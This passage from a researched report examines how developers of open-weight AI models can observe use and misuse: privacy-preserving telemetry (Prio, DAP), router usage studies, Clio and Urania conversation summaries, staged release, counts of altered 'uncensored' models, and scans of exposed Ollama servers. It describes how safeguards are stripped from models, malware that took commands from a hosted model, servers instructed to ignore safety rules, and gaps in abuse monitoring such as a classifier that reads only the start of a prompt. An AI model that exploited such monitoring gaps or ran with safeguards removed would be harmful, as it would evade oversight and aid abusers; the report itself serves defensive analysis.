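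A device that tried to report 50 would fail the second step unless it sent a false curve that is 0 at position 1, because 50 × 49 is 2,450, not 0. The false curve can match the true one at only a few positions, and the device cannot predict which position the servers will pick. Its chance of escaping detection is at most (2M + 1)/F, where M is the number of multiplications to check and F is the number of possible positions. With one multiplication and F at about 2¹²⁸, that is roughly 1 in 10³⁸.

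Prio uses a prime number so that only 0 and 1 pass the proof. In the two-digit example, which doesn't use a prime, a device could pass off 25 as a valid report because 25 × 24 = 600, which ends in two zeros.

Earlier systems could also check reports, but much more slowly. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran Prio on five servers around the world and found it 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while the best comparable method was 267 times slower than that system. A device took 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers to a survey of 434 yes/no questions.

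### Reports that are valid but untrue

The proof shows that a report is a 0 or a 1, but not that it is true. A car that uses Prio cannot report a speed of 100,000 km/h if reports are limited to 200, but it can still report 150 while parked.

Each false report can move a count by at most one. Suppose checks failed open at 50 of 10,000 deployments. One malicious user could raise the count to 51, which hardly matters. But someone whose script posed as 500 deployments could raise it to 550, and the developer might spend a week looking for a fault that didn't exist.

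An attacker would find it harder to hide a fault, because the reports can only add to the count. The attacker could still send 90,000 reports of 0, which would leave the count at 50 but lower the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. Developers should therefore look at the count as well as the percentage.

A developer with ordinary telemetry could check for false reports after collecting them and, for instance, remove thousands of identical ones. This is much harder with split reports because nobody can read them. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that the servers keep a list of registered users and accept only reports signed with a registered key. A university could do this with its students. An open guardrail usually has no accounts, so its developers would have to introduce registration, which many users would dislike more than the telemetry.

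### Trust in the two operators

Prio protects a report as long as at least one server is honest. If both operators pool their shares, they can add 37 and 64 and read the first deployment's answer. Users have to trust the operators not to collude and have no way to check whether they do.

How well this promise protects users depends on who runs the servers. If NVIDIA ran both servers for NeMo Guardrails, a thief who broke into one would learn nothing, but NVIDIA could read every report. The paper suggests pairing a company with an outside auditor or a non-profit such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It also suggests putting the servers in different countries, so that police who seized one could not identify anyone's answers.

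The guarantee covers privacy but not accuracy. A single dishonest operator can falsify the total or have valid reports rejected. If the system counted broken safety checks, a developer who ran one of the servers could hide bad results from the public.

The servers also receive the network address each report comes from, which shows who took part even if the answer is unreadable. Divvi Up, a service that runs one of the two servers for other organisations, has offered Oblivious HTTP since July 2024. Oblivious HTTP passes reports through a relay so that the receiving server doesn't receive the sender's address.

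### Why the total still needs noise

An exact total can reveal an individual answer. If the published count falls from 50 one week to 49 the next, and an observer knows that the only change was that one bank stopped reporting, the observer can tell that the bank's check had failed open. An attacker who controls the network could block every honest report except the bank's, add false reports, and subtract those from the total to get the bank's answer.

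The servers can refuse to publish until enough deployments have reported, but false reports can count towards that minimum. The servers can also add noise to the total, and like a single trusted server they need far less of it than devices that each randomise their own answer. If each of Prio's two servers adds the noise needed for an epsilon of 1, so that neither can compute the exact total, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 2, and fifty failures would still stand out clearly.

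### From COVID-19 apps to Firefox

Prio's first large deployment was for COVID-19 exposure-notification apps, which warned people who had been near someone with the disease. Health authorities wanted to know whether the apps worked, but without learning who had received a warning. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that provides free website certificates through Let's Encrypt, began building a service based on Prio in the summer of 2020 and had it running by the end of the year. By December 2021, ISRG had processed over 12 billion metrics from the apps.

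ISRG renamed the service Divvi Up and opened it to other users. According to Divvi Up's blog, the first, in October 2023, was Horizontal, a non-profit that makes software for human rights defenders. Firefox followed a week later.

Mozilla has strict rules against collecting anything that could reveal, even indirectly, which websites a Firefox user visits. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) explains that Divvi Up lets Firefox gather measurements those rules would otherwise exclude. Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports by July 2026, with peaks of more than 450 million in a week. These figures show that the method works at scale, but they don't measure how useful Mozilla has found the results.

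Divvi Up was still operating in late 2026, and Newsroom America's *Internet Security Research Group Publishes 2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as one of ISRG's three main projects. It appears to depend partly on outside funding, as it accounted for 9% of ISRG's income but 19.2% of its spending from January to October 2025 (ISRG, 2025). A project that relied on Divvi Up would have to consider what would happen if the grants stopped.

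### An internet standard that is nearly finished

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) sets out how devices and servers exchange split reports, so that one organisation's software can work with another's. It calls the two servers the Leader and the Helper. Engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla started work on it in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted a first draft in March 2022.

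DAP was still a draft in autumn 2026. Its twentieth revision, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), is dated 21 October. The working group had reached consensus but was waiting for a write-up, a further revision and another document that DAP depends on. The group had originally aimed to send the protocol to the IETF's leadership in December 2023.

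The delay matters more for open tools than for Firefox, because Mozilla can update most browsers within weeks, while many people still download old versions of NeMo Guardrails. If the protocol changed after a release, the servers might be unable to process reports from old installations, and the developer would lose data on the installations most likely to have unfixed faults.

### The dispute over advertising measurement

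Mozilla's most controversial use of split reports was to measure advertising rather than to find faults in Firefox. Advertisers want to know which adverts lead to purchases, and they usually find out by tracking people from site to site. Under Mozilla's "privacy-preserving attribution", the browser itself would record which adverts a person had seen, and advertisers would receive only totals.

Mozilla included the feature in Firefox 128 in July 2024 and turned it on by default. To turn it off, users had to find the "Website Advertising Preferences" section of the settings and untick a box, according to Hackread's *Mozilla Faces GDPR Complaint Over New Firefox Tracking Feature*.

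On 25 September, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority. The group accused Mozilla of turning the browser into a tracking tool without directly telling users, according to Reuters' *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking* (2024). It wanted Mozilla to switch the feature off by default and delete any unlawfully processed data. TechSpot's *Firefox's upcoming "cookie-less" tracking comes under fire by Austrian privacy watchdog* quotes noyb's Mikolasch as saying it was a shame that Mozilla "believes that users are too dumb to say yes or no".

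TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature* reports that Mozilla defended the feature as a "non-invasive alternative to cross-site tracking". Mozilla described the Firefox version as a prototype that it hoped to turn into a web standard. If advertisers could get their totals this way, they would have less reason to track individuals.

This argument is reasonable for the web as a whole but weaker for Firefox users. Firefox already blocked third-party cookies, a common means of tracking, as Silicon UK's *Mozilla Firefox Slapped With Privacy Complaint* pointed out. For many of its users, the new feature would have given advertisers information they were not getting before, rather than replacing tracking, in the hope of a benefit later if the rest of the industry changed.

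It is unclear how the Austrian authority dealt with the complaint. The technical work continued, and in February 2026 a Mozilla engineer published another draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API* (Thomson, 2026), which adapts the protocol for measuring adverts.

noyb's central objection would stand even if the cryptography were perfect. Prio limits what the servers can learn about a person, but it has no bearing on whether that person wants to help advertisers at all. Someone may refuse to take part in a survey because they dislike its sponsor, and a promise of anonymity doesn't answer that. Mozilla could reply that nobody is harmed by adding an unreadable 1 to a total. But most users can't check that claim, and they had no say in which two organisations they would have to trust.

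Strong cryptography makes it easier to ask for consent. A guardrail's developer could truthfully tell a bank that no single organisation would see whether the bank's checks had failed, and the bank might agree even if it would have refused ordinary telemetry. The purpose would also be easier to defend, since the bank benefits when the developer fixes a fault. Neither point justifies collecting the reports without asking.

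### What a small project would need

The hardest requirement is finding a second operator. Jones and Geoghegan call this the biggest barrier to earlier systems of this kind, and say it was never really technical. A small project could run one server and use Divvi Up for the other. A software foundation or a model registry could also run the second server for many tools at once, so each project wouldn't have to find its own partner. In 2023 Cox, who had left Prio out of Go's telemetry, suggested a similar role for operating system makers. He was willing to reconsider Prio if it or a similar system became a widely accepted standard for open-source telemetry.

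Computing costs are manageable. Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, estimate that a Helper handling 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month on Amazon's cloud, or roughly half a cent per thousand reports. A guardrail with 10,000 weekly reports would have one ten-thousandth of that load, but its bill would not shrink by as much, because even a small service needs a database and someone to maintain it. The project would also have to pay for its own server. Horizontal had support from the Open Technology Fund, which also supported Divvi Up, according to Divvi Up's *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders*.

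Divvi Up publishes its server software, Janus, and client libraries in TypeScript, Rust and Java. Many AI tools, including NeMo Guardrails and vLLM, are Python packages, so their developers would also have to connect one of these libraries to Python or write their own.

The number of participants is a more serious limit, because a small project could detect a badly broken release but not a rare fault. Suppose 200 deployments opt in and are spread evenly over ten versions of a guardrail, and the noise in each version's count has a standard deviation of 2. If an update makes checks fail open at 30% of the 20 deployments that run it, the count for that version will be about six, which is three standard deviations above zero. A fault that affects 5% of them would produce a count of about one, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

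The totals could show a clear rise in failures, but not the call stacks that helped Go's developers reproduce and fix bugs. Split reports are even less useful against misuse, because totals can't identify an abuser, and an abuser could falsely report a 0.

Users would also need a way to check what they were agreeing to. The consent prompt should name both operators. The network traffic would show only random-looking numbers, so the tool should save a readable copy of each value before splitting it, such as "checks failed open this week: yes". Users could then confirm from the public code that the tool splits that value and sends nothing else.

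Jones and Geoghegan advise starting with a single counter, such as the number of users who encountered a certain error that day. For an open guardrail, the obvious choice is the number of deployments where a check failed and let content through unchecked. If the developers only want to know which versions and features people use, a single server that discards network addresses is cheaper and much easier to explain.

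## Hosted open models: what the service can see

A company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't need telemetry to see how people use it, because their messages arrive on its own servers. It normally needs each prompt in readable form to answer it, so it can log, classify or refuse prompts and close accounts, as OpenAI can with its closed models. Publishing the weights doesn't reduce what the host can see of people using its hosted copy, but it lets them switch to running the model elsewhere.

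### Who holds this position

A request often passes through several companies. Suppose a student uses a homework app built on a DeepSeek model. The app sends the question to a router, a service that offers many models through one account. The router forwards it to an inference provider, which runs the model on its GPUs.

| Company | What it receives | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | The student's messages and account details | Close the student's account |
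| Router, such as OpenRouter | Prompts, answers and the app maker's billing details | Refuse requests or cut off the app |
| Inference provider | Prompts and answers | Refuse requests or stop serving the router |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | Requests for files, and prompts if people use the model through the hub | Remove the model or revoke access |
| Original developer, here DeepSeek | Only the requests sent to its own service | Close accounts on its own service |

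*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 inference providers on AI Ping, a Chinese router, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also runs its own service and can observe how its models are used there, but it has no record of requests that other providers handle.

Providers can also change a model before serving it, for example by compressing it, training it further or adding safety filters. If people complain that a hosted model has started giving dangerous advice, the problem may be limited to one provider's copy. The developer would have to test the original weights to find out.

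Companies further from the user know less about who is asking. The homework app may send every student's questions under one API key, the password that identifies the app to the router. If the provider finds someone using the app to write scam messages, it can't close that person's account. It can ask the app maker to act, or block the key and cut off every student.

Tse and colleagues conclude that, once a developer has published a model's weights, checking customers' identities and monitoring use fall mainly to distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model. A host has a reason to monitor use because it wants to avoid scandals. But many customers will pay for a promise that nobody reads their messages, and a banned customer may be able to use the same model at another provider the same day.

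### What OpenRouter's records show

The largest public studies of hosted open models use records from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed metadata for more than 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. The metadata included the time of each request, the model and provider, the number of tokens, the speed, and whether the model used outside tools. The researchers did not have the text of the prompts or answers.

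To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and answers itself:

1. Users who agreed to share data for analysis paid lower prices.
2. OpenRouter took a random sample and passed up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a text classifier from Google.
3. The classifier returned categories, such as computer programming, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The study excluded categories that scored below 0.5.
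4. OpenRouter kept only the totals for each category.

By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of open-model tokens, and programming for 15% to 20%. The roleplay category included games, interactive stories and adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues think people chose open models for these purposes partly because the models often have weaker content filters. Among Chinese open models, roleplay accounted for about 33% of tokens, and programming and technology together for 39%.

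The 52% is a share of tokens, so it does not mean that half of the people using open models were roleplaying. A chat model usually receives the whole conversation again with every new message, so long conversations use far more tokens than short ones. If each of 20 turns adds 200 tokens, the model processes 200 tokens in the first turn, 400 in the second and 4,000 in the last, or 42,000 in total. Twenty separate questions of the same length would use 4,000. Most of the study's charts also leave out prompts that fit none of its main categories.

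The method would be a poor way to find misuse. The classifier read a thousand characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so it read about 4% of a prompt of average length. Someone could put a harmful request at the end of a long document without affecting the category. Even a classifier that read everything would put requests for a fake bank login page and a real one under "programming". The sample also came from people who accepted a discount in return for sharing data, which criminals and companies with confidential documents have good reasons to decline.

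### How use had changed by late 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from the following 12 months. The open-weight share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money because open ones are cheaper.

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar change on a second router, Vercel's AI Gateway, where open models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026. Router data probably overstate open models' share of the whole market, because routers attract customers who compare prices, while a company that uses only one closed model can buy it directly from the developer.

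*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its OpenRouter data covers about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. It also reports results from a newer OpenRouter classifier. The table compares these results with those of the 2025 study.

| | 2025 study | Classifier results, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests classified | About 0.25% | About 0.1% |
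| Models covered in these results | Open-weight only | All |
| Largest use | Roleplay, about 52% of tokens | Agent tasks, 33.3% |
| Second largest | Programming, 15–20% | Coding, 33.2% |

The 2026 results leave at most 27.1% of tokens for roleplay and other uses, the largest of which was classification and tagging. This doesn't prove that fewer people were roleplaying, because agents send such long requests that every other use can shrink as a percentage of tokens even if its absolute volume grows.

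OpenRouter can identify agents without reading any text. It scores each API key on seven signals, including how often its requests use tools and how much time passes between them. In October 2026, keys classified as agents used a tool in 80% of their requests, with a typical gap of 8.5 seconds before the next request. For keys classified as human, the figures were 1% and 47 seconds.

A host could look for misuse in a similar way, such as by searching for 500 new accounts that all send prompts of the same length in the same minute. A university class doing an exercise might produce the same pattern, so the host would still have to investigate. But it could start with the suspicious accounts instead of reading a sample of everyone's messages.

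### What routers miss

These studies leave out the use of models on people's own machines and most use inside large companies. The gap is widest for small models, which are the easiest to run at home. Small models' share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell during 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues note that total use of small models may have grown.

Published figures can omit even the use that passes through a router. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) draws on OpenRouter data that cover only the ten most-used open models each month. In these data, Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later because no Meta model made the top ten. People were still using Meta's Llama models, which were the basis for 11% of new modified models on Hugging Face in February 2026.

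### Failures that only a comparison of hosts reveals

Li and colleagues used AI Ping's request logs and tests from the last three months of 2025 to compare how providers ran the same open models. Only about 11% of requests came from outside China, so the sample complements OpenRouter's, where more than half of usage came from outside the United States.

Some providers handled more than a million requests and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic responded slowly to nearly 5%. Since the same model could be fast at one provider and slow at another, Li and colleagues argue that a model's name alone doesn't describe the service a customer is buying.

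They also found providers that reported failures as successes. Web services normally return the code 200 when a request succeeds, but some returned it with an empty answer after a failure, so the customer's software couldn't distinguish a failure from a successful request that produced no text. This could be dangerous if a guardrail uses a hosted model to check for harmful messages and treats an empty answer as "no problem found", because it would let harmful messages through whenever the check failed this way. The provider's count of successful requests would look normal, and the model's developer would have no data on the fault.

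AI Ping's logs contain sensitive material, so Li and colleagues did not publish prompts, answers, account names, network addresses, API keys or the activity of individual customers over time. They reported traffic in relative rather than absolute terms, for example by setting the volume of DeepSeek-V3/R1 at 1 and expressing the other models' volumes as fractions of it. They released the numbers behind their charts, but not the logs.

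The rules protect customers but make the results harder to check. Li and colleagues don't disclose their threshold for a slow response or how many requests their list of errors is based on, and they acknowledge that outsiders need these details to verify the results. They also work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits from their finding that routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. A host that wants to warn people about failing guardrails could copy the list of exclusions, but it should publish the number of requests and its definition of a failure.

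The rules would also be safer with a minimum group size. If only one hospital uses a certain model through a certain provider, a chart of how that provider's customers use the model describes that hospital's use, even if the chart doesn't name the hospital.

### Clio: summaries of conversations that nobody reads

OpenRouter's categories were fixed in advance, so they could not reveal a kind of use that nobody had expected. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that finds the categories itself. Anthropic built it for its closed Claude models, but any company that hosts an open model could do the same. Clio works in four steps:

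1. A language model summarises each conversation in a few words, such as "help with a tax form", under instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another check looks for private details that have slipped through.
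4. Clio arranges the groups by subject so that analysts can browse them.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also helped to find misuse, including a group of conversations from a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to push web pages up in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across them did, so Anthropic removed the accounts.

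That case also shows the limit of the privacy protection, because someone at Anthropic had to be able to trace the pattern back to the accounts to remove them. Clio reduces how many conversations staff need to read, but the host still has the originals.

Clio's protection also depends on language models following instructions, which they usually do, but not always. The minimum group size is more reliable, but it hides lone abusers along with everyone else whose use is unusual. Clio could reveal a scam run by 300 accounts but would not show one person planning a serious crime.

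### Urania: a mathematical guarantee, with less detail

In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, which applies differential privacy to the same task. It limits how much any one conversation can change the result, rather than relying on a model's discretion. The software adds noise while it groups the conversations. A language model then picks keywords from each conversation, and the software counts them within each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords that are still common. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone. Since that model never receives the conversations, it can't repeat a private detail from one of them, even if it fails to follow its instructions.

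The researchers compared Urania with a system modelled on Clio that had no such guarantee. Urania covered fewer topics under stronger privacy settings, but language models acting as judges often preferred its summaries, possibly because common keywords make summaries short and focused. This preference is of little use to a developer looking for faults, because a summary can read well and still omit the problem the developer needs to find.

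Suppose an open safety classifier handles 10,000 conversations at a host and keeps misjudging the 40 that are in Welsh. If the system drops any keyword with a noisy count below 100, "Welsh" will almost certainly not appear in the summary. The developer could lower the cut-off or add less noise, but either change would expose more about small groups of users.

### Which of these methods could work for local models

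Clio and Urania start with a store of conversations, which the developer of a locally run model doesn't have. Google's system for the Recorder app, which sorts encrypted transcripts inside protected hardware, is a closer fit because it starts with data on the user's device.

| | Clio | Urania | Google's system for Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text starts | The host's servers | The host's servers | The user's phone |
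| Main protection | Instructions to language models and a minimum group size | Noise in the grouping and the keyword counts | Protected hardware and noisy totals |
| Main loss of detail | Small groups | Small groups and rarer topics | Rare topics, and anything the analyst didn't ask about |
| Use with local models | On the operator's own logs | On the operator's own logs | Possible if users agree to upload encrypted text |

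The makers of an inference engine such as Ollama could ask users to share some of their conversations in the same encrypted form. A language model inside the hardware could count how often a safety filter had blocked a harmless question, which a simple counter can't do. The project would need a company to run the hardware. Many people choose local models to keep their conversations on their own machines, and abusers would decline to share theirs.

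A less demanding option is for operators to analyse their own logs. A bank that uses an open guardrail could keep its conversations on its own servers, summarise them there with a tool like Clio, remove anything private from the summary, and send the guardrail's developers one sentence, such as "The filter often blocks questions about inheritance."

### Malware that asked a hosted model for commands

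In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a case of misuse that a host could have seen. Attackers had emailed Ukrainian government bodies an attachment that installed malware known as LAMEHUG. The malware got some of its commands by sending written descriptions of tasks through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It then ran the model's commands to gather information about the computer and find documents to steal. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

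Alibaba published the model but did not receive these requests. The service that handled them could have noticed the same unusual instructions arriving from many computers, a pattern that a download count or an inference engine's usage report would not have shown. Revoking the attackers' access would have left the malware without commands.

But CERT-UA discovered the attack by investigating the emails and the malware, so the case shows only that a host could have detected it. Each request alone may have looked routine, since system administrators also ask for commands that list a computer's hardware and files. The attackers could also have moved to another provider or run the model on a server they controlled, where no independent company would have received the prompts. They may have chosen a public service because its traffic attracts less suspicion than a connection to an unknown server,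 or because it was less work.

### Watching a model before publishing its weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model only through its own service and watch how people use it. This is one form of staged release. The term has also referred more narrowly to publishing increasingly large versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.

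Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. The company first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI. They don't report what the partners found or whether anything in the early stages changed the release, so the case shows that a leading developer can delay releasing its weights, but not how much Z.AI learned from the delay.

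Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 proposal from an American AI company, sets out a longer series of stages:

1. A limited group gets access through an API, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model.
2. The public gets access while the company monitors for misuse.
3. Customers can train the model further on the company's servers, without receiving the weights.
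4. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The third stage gives the best indication of what might happen after publication, because many people who misuse open models start by training away the safeguards. On a hosted training service, the company can detect such attempts, keep its own filters in place and close the account. Thinking Machines concedes that this kind of access also lets people do more harm than an ordinary API does.

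The company has not yet decided how much evidence it should require before moving from one stage to the next. A trial that finds no serious misuse would be weaker evidence than it might seem. Suppose a developer monitors 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and finds no serious misuse. If one user in 1,000 were an abuser, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. But if a million people later used the model, as many as 1,000 of them could still be abusers.

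This calculation assumes that abusers behave the same way when they know the company is watching. Many won't, and a patient one can wait until the weights are released. Monitoring therefore has to be combined with tests of what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Before publishing its own Inkling models, Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they were no more capable of helping with weapons or cyberattacks than open models already available.

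Staged release is better at finding failures than misuse, because legitimate users have no reason to hide the failures they encounter. If a model gives wrong medical doses in one language, the developer may discover this while the model is hosted and correct the weights before anyone downloads them.

A developer that keeps its own service running after publishing a model can still learn from that service. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse on comparable hosted systems to infer how people may be misusing downloaded copies. For example, if a new wording starts to get past the hosted model's safeguards, it will probably work on the downloaded copies too, and the developer can warn the companies that run them. The developer can't tell from its own service how common the abuse is elsewhere, because the people most determined to misuse the model have the strongest reason to run it themselves.

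## Public traces: model registries, code repositories and scans

A developer who can't observe downloaded copies of a model can still look at what other people publish about them. In their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring modified models on public sites, sharing early warnings across the industry, and studying abuse on hosted services. They expect these signals to reveal some kinds of misuse, but acknowledge that the signals "do not close the visibility gap".

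Modified models are worth monitoring because one team that knows how to remove a model's safeguards can publish the result for people without that knowledge to download and run. Publishing the altered model creates a public page with a name and a date, but running it adds at most one to a download count.

### A count of models without safeguards

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted the altered models that people had published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It worked in three steps:

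1. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for such models. This produced 17,727 candidates.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates into categories and rejected about 30% as false matches.
3. 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that used such models, and reduced 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications by classifying and filtering them.

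| Type of project | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Blends of altered models with others | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Applications on GitHub | 1,643 |

Compressed copies matter because they fit on ordinary computers. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, and three accounts had made 52% of all the copies. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies stay available under other accounts and on other sites, such as Ollama's model library.

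People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool made removing safeguards much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards. Growth in new applications on GitHub had sped up several months earlier. 10a Labs links this to Ollama's library, which lets people install an altered model with one command. Ollama is mentioned in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and downloading directly from Hugging Face in the instructions for 14%. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that a developer worried about misuse should track how easy altered models are to install as well as how many exist.

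### What the 25% figure means

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Such content could include adult fiction, and people also use hacking tools to test their own systems.

The other 75% were "ambiguous", so no application counted as harmless. About 16% of the applications process documents, and some of their developers may only have wanted a model that doesn't refuse to summarise a crime report.

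The figures also depend on GPT-5's judgement. 10a Labs says it used a single pass by the classifier, did not check the results against human judgements, and did not measure how many projects the classifier missed or wrongly included. Suppose the classifier labelled 90% of malicious applications correctly and 90% of the others. If M applications were really malicious, it would label

0.9M + 0.1(1,643 − M) = 411

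of them malicious, which gives M ≈ 308, or 19% of the total. If it were right 80% of the time, M would be about 137, or 8%. Two people reading a few hundred randomly chosen projects could have provided a rough estimate of the error rate.

Even a perfect classifier would count projects rather than users or victims. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add, so many of these projects may have had no users apart from their creators. 10a Labs also included projects that only recommend an altered model. But a single application could help a criminal send thousands of scam messages and still count as one project.

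The search missed private projects, other sites such as the Chinese registry ModelScope, and probably many altered models whose names don't show the alteration. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese results. Earlier researchers cited by 10a Labs found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models using other methods, so the total depends heavily on the search method and what is counted.

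A model's developer could still use this method to learn how often people publish altered versions of its model, and whether a new release leads to more of them than the last. The count can't measure how much harm those versions do.

### What a download count measures

Download counts measure requests for files, so they can differ widely from actual use. Lambert and Brand define a download as any web request to the service that hosts a model's files, including requests from programs. An automated test that fetches a model 100 times a day adds 3,000 downloads in 30 days, while a company that downloads the model once and copies it to 1,000 servers adds only one.

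This inflation affects small models most because they take little compute to run in automated tests. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data on roughly 1,500 language models.

To reduce the distortion, Lambert and Brand looked for unusual spikes in each model's daily downloads. They used the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Suppose a model has between 1,000 and 1,400 downloads on the middle half of days, so the range is 400. They set the multiplier at 2.5. In the usual form of the test, the upper limit is

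1,400 + 2.5 × 400 = 2,400,

and a day with 50,000 downloads would stand out as an anomaly.

This filter works well when a script inflates the download count for a single day. It doesn't catch a script that downloads the model 500 times every day, because those downloads become part of the normal level. It can also remove downloads that reflect real interest, such as a surge after a popular video about the model.

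Lambert and Brand applied the filter only to data up to 10 July 2025, which came from Hugging Face. Their later figures come from their own daily records and are unfiltered. Total downloads rose sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Spikes that the filter would have removed could account for some of that growth, but probably not most of it.

They also devised a fairer way to compare models, the Relative Adoption Metric:

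RAM = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after t days.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with about 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model of its size, so its score was 4.8. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week. The comparison partly cancels out automated downloads, provided they inflate the counts of similar models by similar amounts.

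Lambert and Brand found that downloads generally follow the same trends as other measures of use, with some exceptions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of the open-model traffic in their OpenRouter data within about a month of release, without a comparable number of downloads. A developer who relied on download counts would have missed most of that use.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Internet scans give more direct evidence of running models than registries or repositories do. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet, and it has no built-in password check. A scanner can then send a short request to every public internet address and record which ones reply as Ollama would.

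In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, which describes a scan it ran with Censys, a company that maps the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long academic scan that found a similar total number of servers but also counted how many were reachable each day.

| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu, Li and colleagues |
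|---|---|---|
| Length | 293 days | 362 days with data |
| Different addresses in total | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Addresses on an average day | Not given | 13,254 |
| Brief appearances | 36% seen once | 26.4% seen on one day |
| Lasting appearances | 13% seen more than 100 times | 10.3% seen on at least 90 days |
| Data collected | Models, their abilities and some standing instructions | Models and Ollama version |

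The widely reported figure of 175,000 is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers are open at once. Addresses also don't match machines one to one, because a home internet connection may change its address every few days and a cloud company can give a former customer's address to somebody else. Some of the servers may be decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers.

The replies show which models are installed but not who uses them or why. SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the servers advertised "tool calling", the ability to use other software, and treats this as evidence that many are connected to other systems. But a model can support tools without its owner having connected any. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with standing instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. The true number is probably higher because the scan could read only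 some of the instructions. The instructions alone don't show whether anyone used the model to cause harm.

Someone who misuses an open server might not be its owner. Anyone who finds the server can use it to write spam at the owner's expense, so a scan that linked a server to abuse could lead investigators to a victim.

Scans are better at showing whether users install security fixes. Xu, Li and colleagues followed servers running Ollama versions with one of five known flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded at the same address. The true upgrade rate could be higher, because between 30% and 65% of the vulnerable addresses disappeared, and some of those servers may have been upgraded and moved to new addresses. The share of all servers with one of the flaws fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

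A guardrail's developer faces the same problem when publishing a fix for a check that fails open. Download counts for the new version would include new users and automated tests, and wouldn't show how many old installations remained. Scans could help only if the guardrail ran on a server open to the internet and revealed its version. They would miss most well-run installations, as the Ollama scans do.

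### Fingerprints and watermarks

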